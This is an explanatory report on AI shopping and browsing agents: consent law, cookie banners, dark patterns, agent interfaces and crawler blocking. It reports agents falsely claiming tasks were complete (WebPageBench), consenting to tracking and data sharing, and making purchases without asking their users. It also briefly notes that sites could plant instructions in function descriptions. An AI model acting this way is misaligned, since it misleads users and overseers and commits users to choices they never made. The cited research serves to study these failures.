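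Small developers would find it easy to sign requests but harder to earn trust. Creating a key is free, and Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service for issuing agent IDs, modelled on the one Let's Encrypt runs for website certificates. But Meunier and Major point out that an operator can abandon an address and start again under another. Sites therefore have reason to distrust every new address, including those of honest newcomers. Under the IETF draft, a missing signature is no evidence about the visitor, but sites may still refuse unsigned requests.

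Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare has announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, might help with anonymity and access. A site that already knows a user from her logins or purchases can vouch for her with a token that doesn't name her, and her agent can present that token to other sites. A small developer's agent could then gain access based on its user's record rather than the developer's. However, people with no history at a participating site would have no token to present.

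## Terms of service and consent screens

A shop can tell from a valid login or token whose account an agent is using, but not whether the customer agreed to the shop's terms or to the tracking, data sharing and extra charges that come up on the way to checkout. Site owners ask for that agreement on screens written for people to read, and an agent can get past most of them with one click.

### How people agree to terms online

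*Artificial acceptance*, a guide from the UK law firm Cripps, describes two common ways for websites to get visitors to accept their terms. In a browse-wrap agreement, the site links to its terms and treats anyone who keeps using the site as having accepted them. In a click-wrap agreement, the visitor has to tick a box or press a button. Either way, the terms can bind a customer who never read them, provided the seller gave her a fair chance to see them before she bought.

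Courts cannot know what a customer was thinking, so they check whether the page made it reasonably clear that terms applied (notice) and whether the customer did something to show she accepted them (assent). A small link at the foot of a page often fails both tests, because many visitors never scroll that far and people browse the same way whether or not they agree. A checkbox labeled "I agree to the terms" usually passes. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a click on "I Agree" or "Purchase" may count as an electronic signature in the United States.

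Courts enforce click-wrap terms even against sympathetic customers. Proskauer also describes *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot*, in which a scam victim sued a Bitcoin ATM operator. The victim had accepted the operator's terms before completing the transactions, and in February 2026 a federal court in Indiana sent the claim to arbitration.

When an agent shops for a customer, the site may clearly display its terms and receive a click accepting them without the customer ever seeing them.

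### US rules on electronic agents

US law dealt with contracts made by software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that most states have adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds "without review or action by an individual". The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes from this broad definition that AI buying agents can "probably" make binding purchases for their users.

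Section 14 of UETA has three rules. The first two appear in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, and the third in Ohio's version, which Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces:

1. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms.
2. An electronic agent and a person can form a contract, for example when the person does something she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal.
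3. The ordinary law of contract determines the terms.

The second rule covers a person shopping online, because the shop's checkout software is an electronic agent. If she sends her own agent, the first rule applies, and a contract can form without anyone knowing that a deal was about to close. The third rule is just as important because it raises the question of notice again, since a contract for a bag of dog food may exist without including every clause behind the shop's link.

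Under the federal E-SIGN Act, in force since October 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it. The agent's action must be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. A shop can try to show this through actual authority (what the customer told her agent to do) or apparent authority (what the shop reasonably believed she had allowed). *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides on the law of AI agents, notes that the shop can point to the customer's authenticated account.

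Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* explains that merchants treat a logged-in click as authorised because the action, the account and the person have been tightly linked. This reasoning weakens as agents become common. A shop that receives a signed request from an agent knows that software pressed the button, so it may have more reason to check what the customer allowed.

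### Should the click bind a user who never saw the terms?

The main argument for binding the user to terms her agent accepts is that she chose the agent and can limit what it does, while the shop cannot see her instructions. If the agent's clicks did not bind her, she could disown any purchase she regretted. UETA's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool and holds the person who uses it responsible for the results. An agent can also read thirty pages of terms in seconds, while few customers would read them at all.

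Terms can bind a customer who hasn't read them because she had a fair chance to see them, but a customer who sends an agent may get no such chance. The law often treats what a human agent knows as known to the person who appointed him, so one could argue that the AI agent saw the terms for her. Cripps points out, however, that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says "I Agree," Who's Consenting?* still gives agency as the orthodox European answer, though it accepts that the software has no legal personality. UETA's commentary was written for programs that follow preset instructions and left more autonomous ones to the courts.

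The law is even harder to apply when an agent makes a mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that fills a gap in its instructions by ordering enough matcha tea for 100 self-heating mugs. UETA lets a person undo some errors she makes in dealing with the other side's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if that software gave her no chance to prevent or correct them. It is less clear that this covers an error by her own agent, and most shops show a confirmation page, which provides that chance anyway.

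These arguments are stronger for binding the user to the goods and the price than for binding her to the rest of the terms. Someone who asks for dog food has authorised a purchase on the usual conditions, but it is doubtful that she has authorised giving up her right to sue. A court would probably still enforce a clause waiving that right. Courts do so when people click for themselves, as in *Beckett*, and a court that regards the agent as her tool may see no difference.

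### Terms that forbid agents

Some terms of service prohibit agents from using a site at all. Pattison and colleagues cite Amazon, eBay, LinkedIn and the *New York Times* as examples of sites whose terms restrict automated access. Such terms may prohibit bots and other automated visits, scraping, customers sharing their login details, and the use of the site's content for AI.

Whether a clause in a site's terms of service covers a user-directed agent depends on what the clause bans. A ban on bots or automated access covers an agent whatever it does. A ban on scraping might not cover an agent that adds one item to a shopping basket. A ban on sharing credentials covers an agent that has the user's password, but arguably not one that works in a browser where the user has already logged in.

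A platform could instead require agents to identify themselves, which would let it set limits for them without blocking the agents its customers use. It could also admit agents on conditions, such as requiring a person to approve each payment. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity concerned identification as well as access, since it alleged that the Comet agent's requests looked like ordinary browsing. Lawyers are nevertheless encouraging retailers to ban agents. Mondaq (2026) advises them to prohibit automated agents explicitly and to make customers' consent to the terms conspicuous.

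The advice follows an August 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court treated Comet as a tool and found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. The court did not rule out claims under a site's terms. Whether a site can sue the developer for breach is a separate question, but the ruling makes the user the obvious person to hold to a ban on agents. A platform can also punish the user without going to court. Pattison and colleagues report that X's head of product threatened to ban anyone who experimented with automated access in the style of OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves.

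When an agent accepts terms that ban agents, the user breaches the contract immediately if the click binds her, and the site has no contractual ban to enforce against her if it doesn't. The site would therefore have to rely on the agent's click to enforce its ban on agents. Customers who accepted the same terms in person, perhaps years earlier, cannot argue that an agent's click failed to bind them.

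*Delegating to Machines* asks whether a merchant has agreed to deal with AI agents, because UETA applies only if both parties have agreed to do business electronically. A merchant that bans agents could say it never agreed to deal with them. But any online merchant has agreed to electronic sales, and one that has charged the card and sent the goods will struggle to deny the contract exists.

### What EU law requires of consent to tracking

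Agreeing to be tracked is legally different from agreeing to buy. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a site to obtain consent before it stores or reads cookies on a visitor's device, unless the cookies are strictly necessary for a service the visitor requested. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative act. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's highest court held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent.

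An agent can click "Accept all", but the GDPR requires consent to indicate the user's own wishes. *AI Agents Are Browsing the Web*, by the consent-software vendor CookieChimp, argues that such a click is "almost certainly not" valid consent. This is convincing when the user gave no instruction about cookies, because she did not know who wanted her data or why, and she did nothing to agree.

CookieChimp's argument is weaker when the user did give the agent an instruction. Under the GDPR's preamble, a person can consent by choosing technical settings, so her instruction could be the affirmative act, and the agent would only be passing it on. "Let this newspaper measure which articles I read" might be specific enough, but "Accept cookies everywhere" would not be, because it covers companies and purposes she has never heard of.

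Refusing tracking on a user's behalf is much simpler than consenting to it. An agent can always refuse for her, because only consent has to meet requirements to be valid. If the agent leaves a banner unanswered, the effect depends on where she is. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) treats an unanswered banner as a refusal in Germany and Spain, but as leaving her opted in under California's rules.

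An agent might bind its user to a purchase but fail to give valid consent to tracking. A seller can rely on what it reasonably believed about the customer's agreement. But a site that tracks visitors in the EU must be able to prove that the person consented, and an agent's click looks the same in its logs as the person's own.

### What agents do at cookie banners

In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for consent signals that an agent sends before its user has had a real chance to notice or intervene. Several experiments show that agents do this.

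For *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl built a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website and asked three models to summarise the main article. The site showed one of three cookie banners. "Accept All" was always on the first screen, while "Deny All" was behind a settings button. The table gives the number of trials in which each model accepted all cookies.

| Banner | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
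|---|---|---|---|
| Footer that visitors can ignore | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Box that blocks the page | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Box with alarming and contradictory claims | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

None of the models opened the settings in any of the 90 trials, so none clicked "Deny All". Claude and Gemini accepted the footer banner although they could have read the article without touching it. The third banner warned that its offer would expire and claimed that 97.3% of users chose "full activation", which apparently deterred the models. An ordinary, polite banner was therefore much more effective at getting them to accept than an obviously manipulative one. The experiment used one site and models that are now old, so the rates matter less than the models' habit of clicking the first button that removes the banner.

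The software around the model may handle a cookie banner before the model sees it. Secure Privacy, another seller of consent software, summarises the tests of eight agents in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*. Browser Use accepted cookies on every test page because its bundled browser extension does so automatically. Comet's ad blocker removed the banner before it appeared. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Computer Use clicked "accept all" when the banner blocked the page, while Claude for Chrome and Browserbase's Director rejected cookies in at least one scenario. Only Google's Project Mariner stopped to ask the user.

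*Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) studied agents crawling live websites. In 83% of the clicks that researchers classified as accepting, the agent's stated goal mentioned cookies or consent, so most of these clicks were not accidental. Even after consent clicks that the researchers could not confirm, pages that reloaded contacted an average of four new domains.

### Manipulative designs

A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks people into acting against their own interests. Examples include extras already added to the shopping basket and questions with double negatives. Three studies from 2025 compared how agents and people cope with dark patterns.

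*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 700 tasks containing dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. Of these tasks, 100 used saved copies of real websites and the rest were generated. The dark patterns succeeded in 55% to 79% of attempts by agents, depending on the agent and the set of tasks, and in 31% to 33% of attempts by 200 people. Agents almost always completed versions of the generated tasks without dark patterns, so the dark patterns caused the failures.

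Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found no such gap between agents and people. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live shopping and service websites and set 313 tasks. Five agents fell for 32% to 38% of the dark patterns, and 29 people fell for 33%.

The two studies' results probably differ because the designs they tested related differently to the agent's task. Cuvin and colleagues asked one agent to find the best air fryer and showed it a pop-up claiming that one of the air fryers would soon sell out. The agent closed the pop-up but later treated the claim as a sign of quality. Guo and colleagues used false popularity claims to promote things the user hadn't asked for, such as a free trial, and agents declined more than 90% of the time. Agents seem better at refusing irrelevant offers than at disregarding false claims about the product they are looking for.

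The studies agree much more closely on options that a site selects in advance. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents and 22 people on 16 designs, including a pre-ticked box for sharing personal information.

| Study | Design | Agents that fell for it | People who fell for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues | Costs or items added without asking | 50% to 86% of attempts | 55% |
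| Guo and colleagues | Option selected in advance | 63% to 87% of attempts | 56% |
| Tang and colleagues | Pre-ticked box for data sharing | Four of six agents | 67% |

In the last test, four agents failed, while the other two, OpenAI's Operator and Claude Computer Use, stopped to ask the user. Two of the four had noticed the box, and one reasoned that it was already ticked, "so I don't need to interact with that one". These agents treated the box as a finished part of the form, although their user had not made that choice.

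Agents also spend money when a site requires payment to complete a task. Nitu and colleagues gave their models a fictitious payment card and asked them to enter any competition on the newspaper's site. Entry required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude each bought one in all ten trials, and Gemini did in seven. None of the models subscribed when the task was only to read sports news.

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to deceptive designs. They base this on one model, Qwen-2.5-VL, where the designs' success rate rose from 38.5% with the smallest version to 73.7% with the largest. But the smallest version completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and a model that fails early in a task may never reach the deceptive design. Among the leading models, GPT-5 did slightly better than the older GPT-4o. Newer models might improve further, although better reasoning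 does not guarantee it. One agent recognised the question "Do you oppose not allowing us to share your personal information" as deceptive, worked out what it meant, and still chose the wrong answer.

Warning the agents about dark patterns reduced their success by an average of 12%, and having a second model point them out reduced it by 29%. Human supervision may help more. In the study by Tang and colleagues, people who watched a recording of Operator and could stop it avoided the pre-ticked box 80% of the time, compared with 33% when people did the task alone. Each figure comes from about 11 people. Supervision improved results on ten of the 16 designs and worsened them on two. Supervisors noticed fewer dark patterns than people working alone, because they looked only at what the agent had chosen.

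### People seldom read these screens either

One could object that nobody was making these decisions before agents took over. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a field experiment with cookie banners, found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not push them to. Participants in the SusBench study said they dismissed such screens by reflex. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* endorses an argument that most privacy policies and terms of service are "pseudo-contract", which courts should not enforce against anyone.

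The objection refutes the idea that a person's click is usually informed. It also means that a developer can do as well as most users without matching an attentive reader. But it does not make an agent's click equivalent to a person's.

People who skip the text often notice the result. When a site in Tang and colleagues' experiment added an extra item to the basket, 70% of people working alone caught and corrected it. Four of the six agents did not, including one that saw the duplicate and still paid. A customer who never sees the basket has no chance to correct the error before the agent pays.

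People also make different choices about cookies, but an extension that always accepts them makes the same choice for every user of the agent. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a German survey of about 1,000 internet users in which 24% reported accepting all cookies, 21% rejecting all and 33% customising their settings. Respondents probably accept all cookies more often than they reported, given what Farronato and colleagues observed, but the survey shows that many people want something other than "accept all".

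People skip long terms because reading them takes more time than the purchase is worth. Agents can read them much faster, but one agent in the DECEPTICON tests remarked of some terms and conditions, "Of course, nobody reads these", and pressed accept, even though it had been warned about manipulative designs. Developers could reasonably expect their agents to read terms before accepting them.

### One purchase with four consent points

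Suppose a customer in Germany has given her agent standing instructions about privacy and spending. She now asks it to buy one bag of dog food for at most €50 from a shop she has never used.

| Screen | What the agent can do without asking | When it should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | Refuse all cookies that the shop does not need, even if this takes extra clicks | The shop will not open unless she accepts tracking |
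| Pre-ticked monthly delivery | Untick it, because she asked for one bag | The bag costs more than €50 without the subscription |
| Sharing her details with "partners" | Refuse, and give only what payment and delivery require | The shop will not sell to her otherwise |
| Terms of sale | Accept ordinary terms after checking them against her list | They contain something on the list, such as a limit on returns or a ban on agents |

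At the first three screens, the agent can refuse without asking her because she still gets what she asked for. She might miss a discount if it refuses by mistake, but a mistaken acceptance could cost her money every month. EU law entitles her to a refund of extra charges that a shop added through a pre-ticked box, but she would first have to notice them.

Terms of service are harder for an agent to handle than consent screens because the only way to refuse them is to leave the shop. Asking the user to read every set of terms would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but accepting them all would sometimes give up rights the user cares about. For a small purchase, a workable compromise is for the agent to check the terms against a list of clauses that matter to the user. For a lease or a loan, the agent should show the user the full terms.

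Developers would have to give users somewhere to record these instructions. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a set of standard preferences for agents, based on existing privacy laws, studies of how people opt out, and an audit of AI products from 22 companies. Agents also have to be able to carry out the preferences. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes managing cookie settings.

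The agent could send her one message before payment that lists the total price, any recurring charges, the clauses that need her decision and any remaining questions. Participants who supervised Operator almost always checked its actions when it asked them to confirm. But an agent that missed the ticked box would also leave it out of the message, so its software should compare the final order page with her original request before asking her to approve.

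## Interfaces built for agents

Cookie banners and pre-ticked boxes mislead agents partly because an agent has to infer what each control does from the page's design. An interface built for agents removes some of this guesswork by describing the site's content or functions in a form meant for software.

### Booking a table in three ways

Suppose a customer asks her agent to book a table for four at 7 p.m. on Friday, 13 November. The restaurant's page has a calendar, a list of free times and a short form.

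An agent that works from screenshots sends its model a picture of the page, and the model returns the position of the next click. The agent's software clicks there, takes another screenshot and repeats the process until the task is finished. *WebFovea* (2026), a paper on such agents, gives Anthropic's and Google's computer-use models as examples.

An agent that works from page code gives its model a numbered text list of the page's fields and buttons. If item 47 is the button for 13 November, the model can reply "click 47". The agent does not have to find the button on a screen, but it still goes through the calendar, the times and the form one step at a time.

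With a declared function, the restaurant states what software may ask for and what information it must supply. Under WebMCP, a proposed web standard, the page could contain this:

```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "book_table",
  description: "Book a table at this restaurant",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      date: { type: "string", description: "YYYY-MM-DD" },
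      time: { type: "string", description: "24-hour local time" },
      guests: { type: "integer" }
    },
    required: ["date", "time", "guests"]
  },
  async execute({ date, time, guests }) {
    const id = await bookTable(date, time, guests);
    return { content: [{ type: "text", text: `Booked: ${id}` }] };
  }
});
```

The model reads the description, fills in the three inputs and gets back a booking number. `bookTable` can be the same code that runs when a person presses the "Book" button.

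Token use depends mostly on how much the model has to read at each step. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents on simulated online shops. The agent that read page code used about 241,000 tokens over some 23 steps, or roughly 10,000 per step. The table applies the per-step figure to a ten-step booking, and assumes 1,500 tokens for each screenshot and 1,000 for each function call and its result.

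| Method | Approximate tokens | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 15,000 if the model sees only the latest picture, 82,500 if it sees all earlier ones again | Clicking next to the right day, missing text further down the page |
| Page code | 100,000 | Calendar days without labels, buttons that change after the model has read the list |
| Declared function | 2,000 | A misread date format, or a request that no input covers, such as a table outdoors |

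An agent may also report a booking that it never made. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses six mock sites that log every action. One agent declared all of its tasks finished, but according to the logs it had finished only 59%. If a site's booking function returns a booking number, the agent's software can check for that number before telling the customer that she has a table.

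### The main designs

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. A company runs an MCP server, which sends agents a list of functions with descriptions. The agent's software shows the list to the model, passes the model's chosen call to the server and returns the answer, without opening a web page. Any agent that supports MCP can use the server. PPC Land's *Chrome's WebMCP could end AI agents' pixel parsing nightmare* reports that Amazon opened its advertising APIs through MCP in February 2026, but that service is for businesses, so it is little evidence of how many shops or restaurants run a server.

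WebMCP works similarly inside a web page. The page declares its functions to the browser, and an agent in that browser can call them. Brosset (2026), in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps*, explains that Microsoft and Google are developing it together at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards. The functions run in the page, so they use the customer's logged-in session and do not identify the agent to the site. The Drop Times' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support* notes that WebMCP needs an open tab and does not work in a browser running without a screen. It therefore suits agents in the customer's own browser better than many that run on a developer's servers.

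Google (2026) announced a public trial of WebMCP on 9 June, starting with version 149 of Chrome. Google's *Intent to Experiment* schedules the trial to end with version 156 and estimates a general release in version 157. When the trial began, Google's Gemini in Chrome was reportedly the only agent that called the functions. According to *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026), Microsoft's Edge supports WebMCP only behind an experimental setting, and the makers of Firefox and Safari have not committed to it.

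The design is also unfinished. W3C's architecture, privacy and security reviewers had not yet given their verdicts as of 20 August, according to the meeting minutes in *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group warns that the current design will become effectively permanent if companies build on it before others have commented.

Simplified text versions of pages are easier to provide. Cloudflare's Markdown for Agents sends an agent the page's text in Markdown, a plain format that keeps headings and links but drops the layout. Once the site owner turns it on, any agent that can read text can use it. Galilee and colleagues promote it as a way to save tokens and bandwidth but give no figures for adoption. A text version helps an agent read the restaurant's menu, but the agent still needs another way to book the table.

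llms.txt, which Jeremy Howard proposed in 2024, is a site owner's own guide to the site for language models. A server log does not reveal whether a model used the file, so a count of the sites that publish it would not show how many agents benefit.

Lù, Kamath and colleagues made a broader proposal in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025). They argue that researchers should design an "agentic web interface" instead of adapting agents to pages built for people, and they set out six principles for it, including safety, efficiency and standardisation. The proposal doesn't include a specification that sites could implement, so there is no adoption to measure.

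### Browsing compared with calling functions

An early study, *Beyond Browsing* (2024), compared agents that call APIs with agents that browse, using WebArena, a set of working copies of typical websites. The API agents did better on most of the sites, and agents that could do both did best on all of them. Those agents used both methods in 77.7% of tasks, because browsing covered what the APIs left out.

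Steiner and colleagues gave 91 shopping tasks to four agents, each run on four models from 2025. The HTML agent read page code. The index agent searched a prepared copy of all the shops' pages and bought things through functions. The other two called each shop's functions, one through MCP and the other through NLWeb, an extension of MCP that lets an agent query a site in ordinary language. The last three columns show the four models' average results on the 15 tasks that involved filling a basket or checking out.

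| Interface | All tasks completed | Tokens | Time | Purchase tasks completed | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 241,000 | 291 s | 77% | 163,000 | 204 s |
| Search index | 68% | 47,000 | 50 s | 80% | 14,000 | 24 s |
| MCP | 62% | 140,000 | 62 s | 82% | 178,000 | 75 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,000 | 53 s | 82% | 86,000 | 48 s |

Functions saved a lot of time, but the MCP agents completed only slightly more purchases than the HTML agents, 49 of 60 attempts compared with 46. They also used slightly more tokens on these tasks. Steiner and colleagues explain that agents often ran several searches before buying, partly to find the product identifiers that the functions required. A booking function that asks for a restaurant's internal number would cause the same extra work.

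Part of the gap in search tasks may come from the search systems rather than the interfaces. The index, MCP and NLWeb agents all used a search system that matches products by meaning, while the HTML agent used each shop's ordinary search box. A shop could improve its search box without building anything for agents.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) found a much worse result for MCP. The study tested agents on 729 tasks on three business platforms, including one made by ServiceNow, the researchers' employer. One kind of agent called functions through an MCP server, another used a browser, and a third wrote its own commands to the platform's API from a terminal, a text window for running programs. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

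| Model | MCP functions | Browser | Terminal and API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The MCP agents failed mainly because the functions did not cover the tasks. One agent that had to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but opened a support ticket instead, because the server had no function for ordering. Having many functions was not enough, since the agents did worst on ServiceNow, whose server offered 83 narrow functions, and best on ERPNext, whose server offered seven general ones. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the narrow functions with a single one that could make any API call, the agents recovered nearly all of the difference.

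These results are compatible with Steiner and colleagues' because the two teams used different kinds of server. Steiner and colleagues built MCP servers for shops whose tasks they already knew, while Bechard and colleagues used popular open-source servers without adapting them. *GUI vs. CLI*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, shows the effect of coverage within one experiment on 440 desktop tasks. The best agent that worked from the screen completed 59.1% of them, and the best agent that used written commands completed 48.2%. Adding missing commands raised the second figure to 69.3%. The researchers used the test's own checks to decide what to add, so a developer who cannot see the tasks in advance should expect a smaller gain.

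Better models may be reducing the advantage of functions over screens. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compared the same model using either a screen or an API with the same operations, and the scores differed by at most four points. The tasks involved navigating 3D scenes and marking objects in video, so the result is only indirect evidence about websites. Aggarwal and Welleck note that agents using screens lagged far behind two years earlier. If that trend holds for websites, functions will save time and money but will make less difference to whether an agent succeeds.

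Agents also have to choose to use the functions. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a test of desktop software in which even strong models called the available functions on only 36.3% of tasks. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), agents that had MCP functions for a programming task used only those functions in six of 21 runs. Telling the agents to use the functions did not fix this, but removing the alternative did. A restaurant cannot do that because people still need its web page.

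### Do agents need their own entrance?

Supporters of separate interfaces argue that the mismatch between agents and websites built for people harms everyone. Galilee and colleagues say that booking a table could take one exchange instead of nine. They also report that bots on Cloudflare's network make billions of requests for pages that have not changed since the last visit. Cloudflare sells tools for building these interfaces, but the experiments support its claim about speed.

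*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026; first circulated in June 2025), by contrast, starts from the observation that agents can already use existing interfaces. The paper is about lock-in, where the difficulty of switching keeps customers from leaving a service. A large platform becomes more valuable to each user as others join, so it gains by making its data hard to move to a rival. Until recently, a platform could do this by not offering an API. A rival could write software to operate the platform's pages, but that software was expensive and broke whenever the pages changed.

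Marro and Torr argue that agents remove this protection because they can convert data between formats and operate a page much as a person does. A restaurant owner with years of reservations on one booking platform could have an agent copy them to a competitor, or keep the two calendars synchronized, without asking either company for an API. They cite agents' scores on WebArena, which rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people.

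Marro and Torr conclude too much from the WebArena results. WebArena measures whether an agent can complete a task on a site that lets it in, but a platform can refuse a capable agent, as the reCAPTCHA v3 tests showed, or suspend the owner's account. Marro and Torr acknowledge such countermeasures but expect closing a platform to bring little benefit. That benefit depends on how well platforms can recognise agents.

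Moving the data also removes only part of the lock-in. The restaurant still has to stay on the old platform if diners look for tables there, although an agent makes it easier to be on both. Marro and Torr accept that lock-in could return at the level of the agents. A company whose agent serves millions of people could bargain with booking platforms, and its agent could favour restaurants on the platforms that pay.

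The two positions overlap, because Marro and Torr also want sites to help agents, for example by attaching the matching API call to a "Submit Order" button. The difference matters when a site doesn't want to help them. If agents can still use the page, a site gains little by offering poor functions, because its customers' agents will go back to the page. If the site blocks agents from the page, they have to accept whatever functions it offers. Agents' access to ordinary pages is therefore worth keeping even if function calls become the normal way to book a table.

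### What a new interface does not solve

A site owner decides which functions to declare. The restaurant could let agents make bookings but not cancel them, or offer only its set menu. Bechard and colleagues recommend that a platform's API support everything a user can do through its screens, but WebMCP does not require this.

A company could also favour its own agent. At the W3C meeting in August, Yoav Weiss said that developers want to know which agents their users have so they can test with them, and suggested something like a user-agent string. The same information would let a shop give its own assistant better functions than a rival's. Withholding it would make this harder, but would also stop an honest site owner from finding out why one company's agent keeps failing. Participants had not settled how a site would learn whether the agent had done what its user wanted.

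The agent's version can also stop matching the page. Suppose the restaurant starts charging €20 per person for late cancellations and updates its booking page but not the function's description. An agent could then accept the charge without being able to tell the customer about it. The risk is greater for an MCP server or a separately maintained text copy than for a WebMCP function that runs the page's own code, but even that function's description is separate text. An agent could compare the function's answer with the page before confirming the booking, but this would use up some of the tokens the function saved.

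A dishonest site could make the two versions differ on purpose, for instance by leaving a fee out of the text that agents read. It could also put instructions to the model in a function's description or a permissions file.

A separate interface also doesn't repair the page itself. If the calendar has no labels, a blind customer's screen reader will have as much trouble with it as an agent that reads page code. The W3C minutes describe better-labelled HTML as a different but complementary problem to the one WebMCP addresses. Labels would help that customer whether or not she uses an agent, and they would help agents on sites that never declare a function.

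## Blocking crawlers and charging them

A restaurant that offers agents a booking function may still want to block training crawlers from its menu or charge them for access. To do either, it must be able to refuse requests. Many site owners leave this to a reverse proxy, such as Cloudflare's or Akamai's network, which receives every request before the site's own server does.

### How a network refuses a request

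The site's domain name leads to the proxy rather than to the site's server, so the proxy can turn a visitor away before the site does any work. It handles each request roughly like this:

1. If the request gives the name of a known bot, the proxy checks the name against a signature or the operator's published IP addresses.
2. If the request names no bot, the proxy compares its browser fingerprint (small details of how the software connects and describes itself) and its behaviour with those of known programs.
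3. The proxy puts a recognised bot in a category, such as search, training or agents.
4. It looks up the site owner's setting for that category and page.
5. It sends the page or refuses.

Liu and colleagues write that a site can refuse a crawler by returning an error code such as 403 ("Forbidden"), a substitute page such as a CAPTCHA, or fake content, which Cloudflare's Labyrinth tool serves to crawlers. A site owner can also write blocking rules on her own server, but then she has to keep the list of bots up to date.

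Blocking works on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, provided the proxy recognises them. Liu and colleagues found that blocking protected sites better than robots.txt, but that the block lists left out some AI crawlers. Blocking also could not stop Google, Meta and the data company Webz.io from using pages for training, in Google's case because it uses the same crawler for search and AI training.

### Cloudflare's new settings

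According to Cloudflare, crawlers that serve both purposes make up 36.6% of verified crawler traffic on its network. In response, the company announced in July 2026 that from 15 September it would block training bots by default on pages with advertising, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*. Sites that blocked training would also have shut out Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot.

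After talks with the crawlers' operators, Cloudflare took a milder approach, replacing its single "Block AI Bots" switch with separate controls for search, training and agents. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* explains the two main choices for training.

| Visitor | "Disallow AI Training" | "Block" |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers used only for training, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot | Refused | Refused |
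| Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot | Admitted for search | Refused, even for search |
| Other crawlers that mix search and training | Refused | Refused |

Google, Apple and Microsoft keep their access because Cloudflare has labelled them "Accountable". An operator earns the label by letting sites opt out of training and of AI summaries, showing them which pages it used, and promising that opting out of training will not lower their search ranking. It can also qualify by committing to a deadline for each of these.

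For these three companies, "Disallow AI Training" therefore does not block the crawler. Cloudflare lets it in and adds a request to the site's robots.txt, which the site owner has to trust Google or Apple to honour. Bing does not yet support such a request, so the setting has no effect on Microsoft.

Cloudflare only recommends settings to new sites, so Lacsina's *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* overstates the change. For sites with advertising, Cloudflare suggests admitting search crawlers, disallowing training and blocking agents on pages that carry ads. For other sites, it suggests admitting all three. It does block agents on pages with ads for existing customers who had used the old switch, unless they change the setting.

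Cloudflare says that fewer than 1% of sites block search crawlers, while 17% restrict AI training. These figures come from a vendor and describe its own customers, but they are consistent with an independent measurement. Liu and colleagues found that over 10% of consistently popular sites had named AI crawlers in robots.txt to keep them out. A few later removed the rule, probably because they had signed licensing deals with AI companies.

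### Visitors caught by mistake

The published error figures, including those from Wang and colleagues and from DataDome, mostly measure how many bots get through. Providers seldom publish how often they refuse legitimate visitors, but even a low rate matters when most visitors are people. Suppose a site gets a million visits, 5,000 from agents in ordinary browsers and the rest from people. A detector that catches 90% of those agents and wrongly refuses 1% of people would turn away 4,500 agents and 9,950 people.

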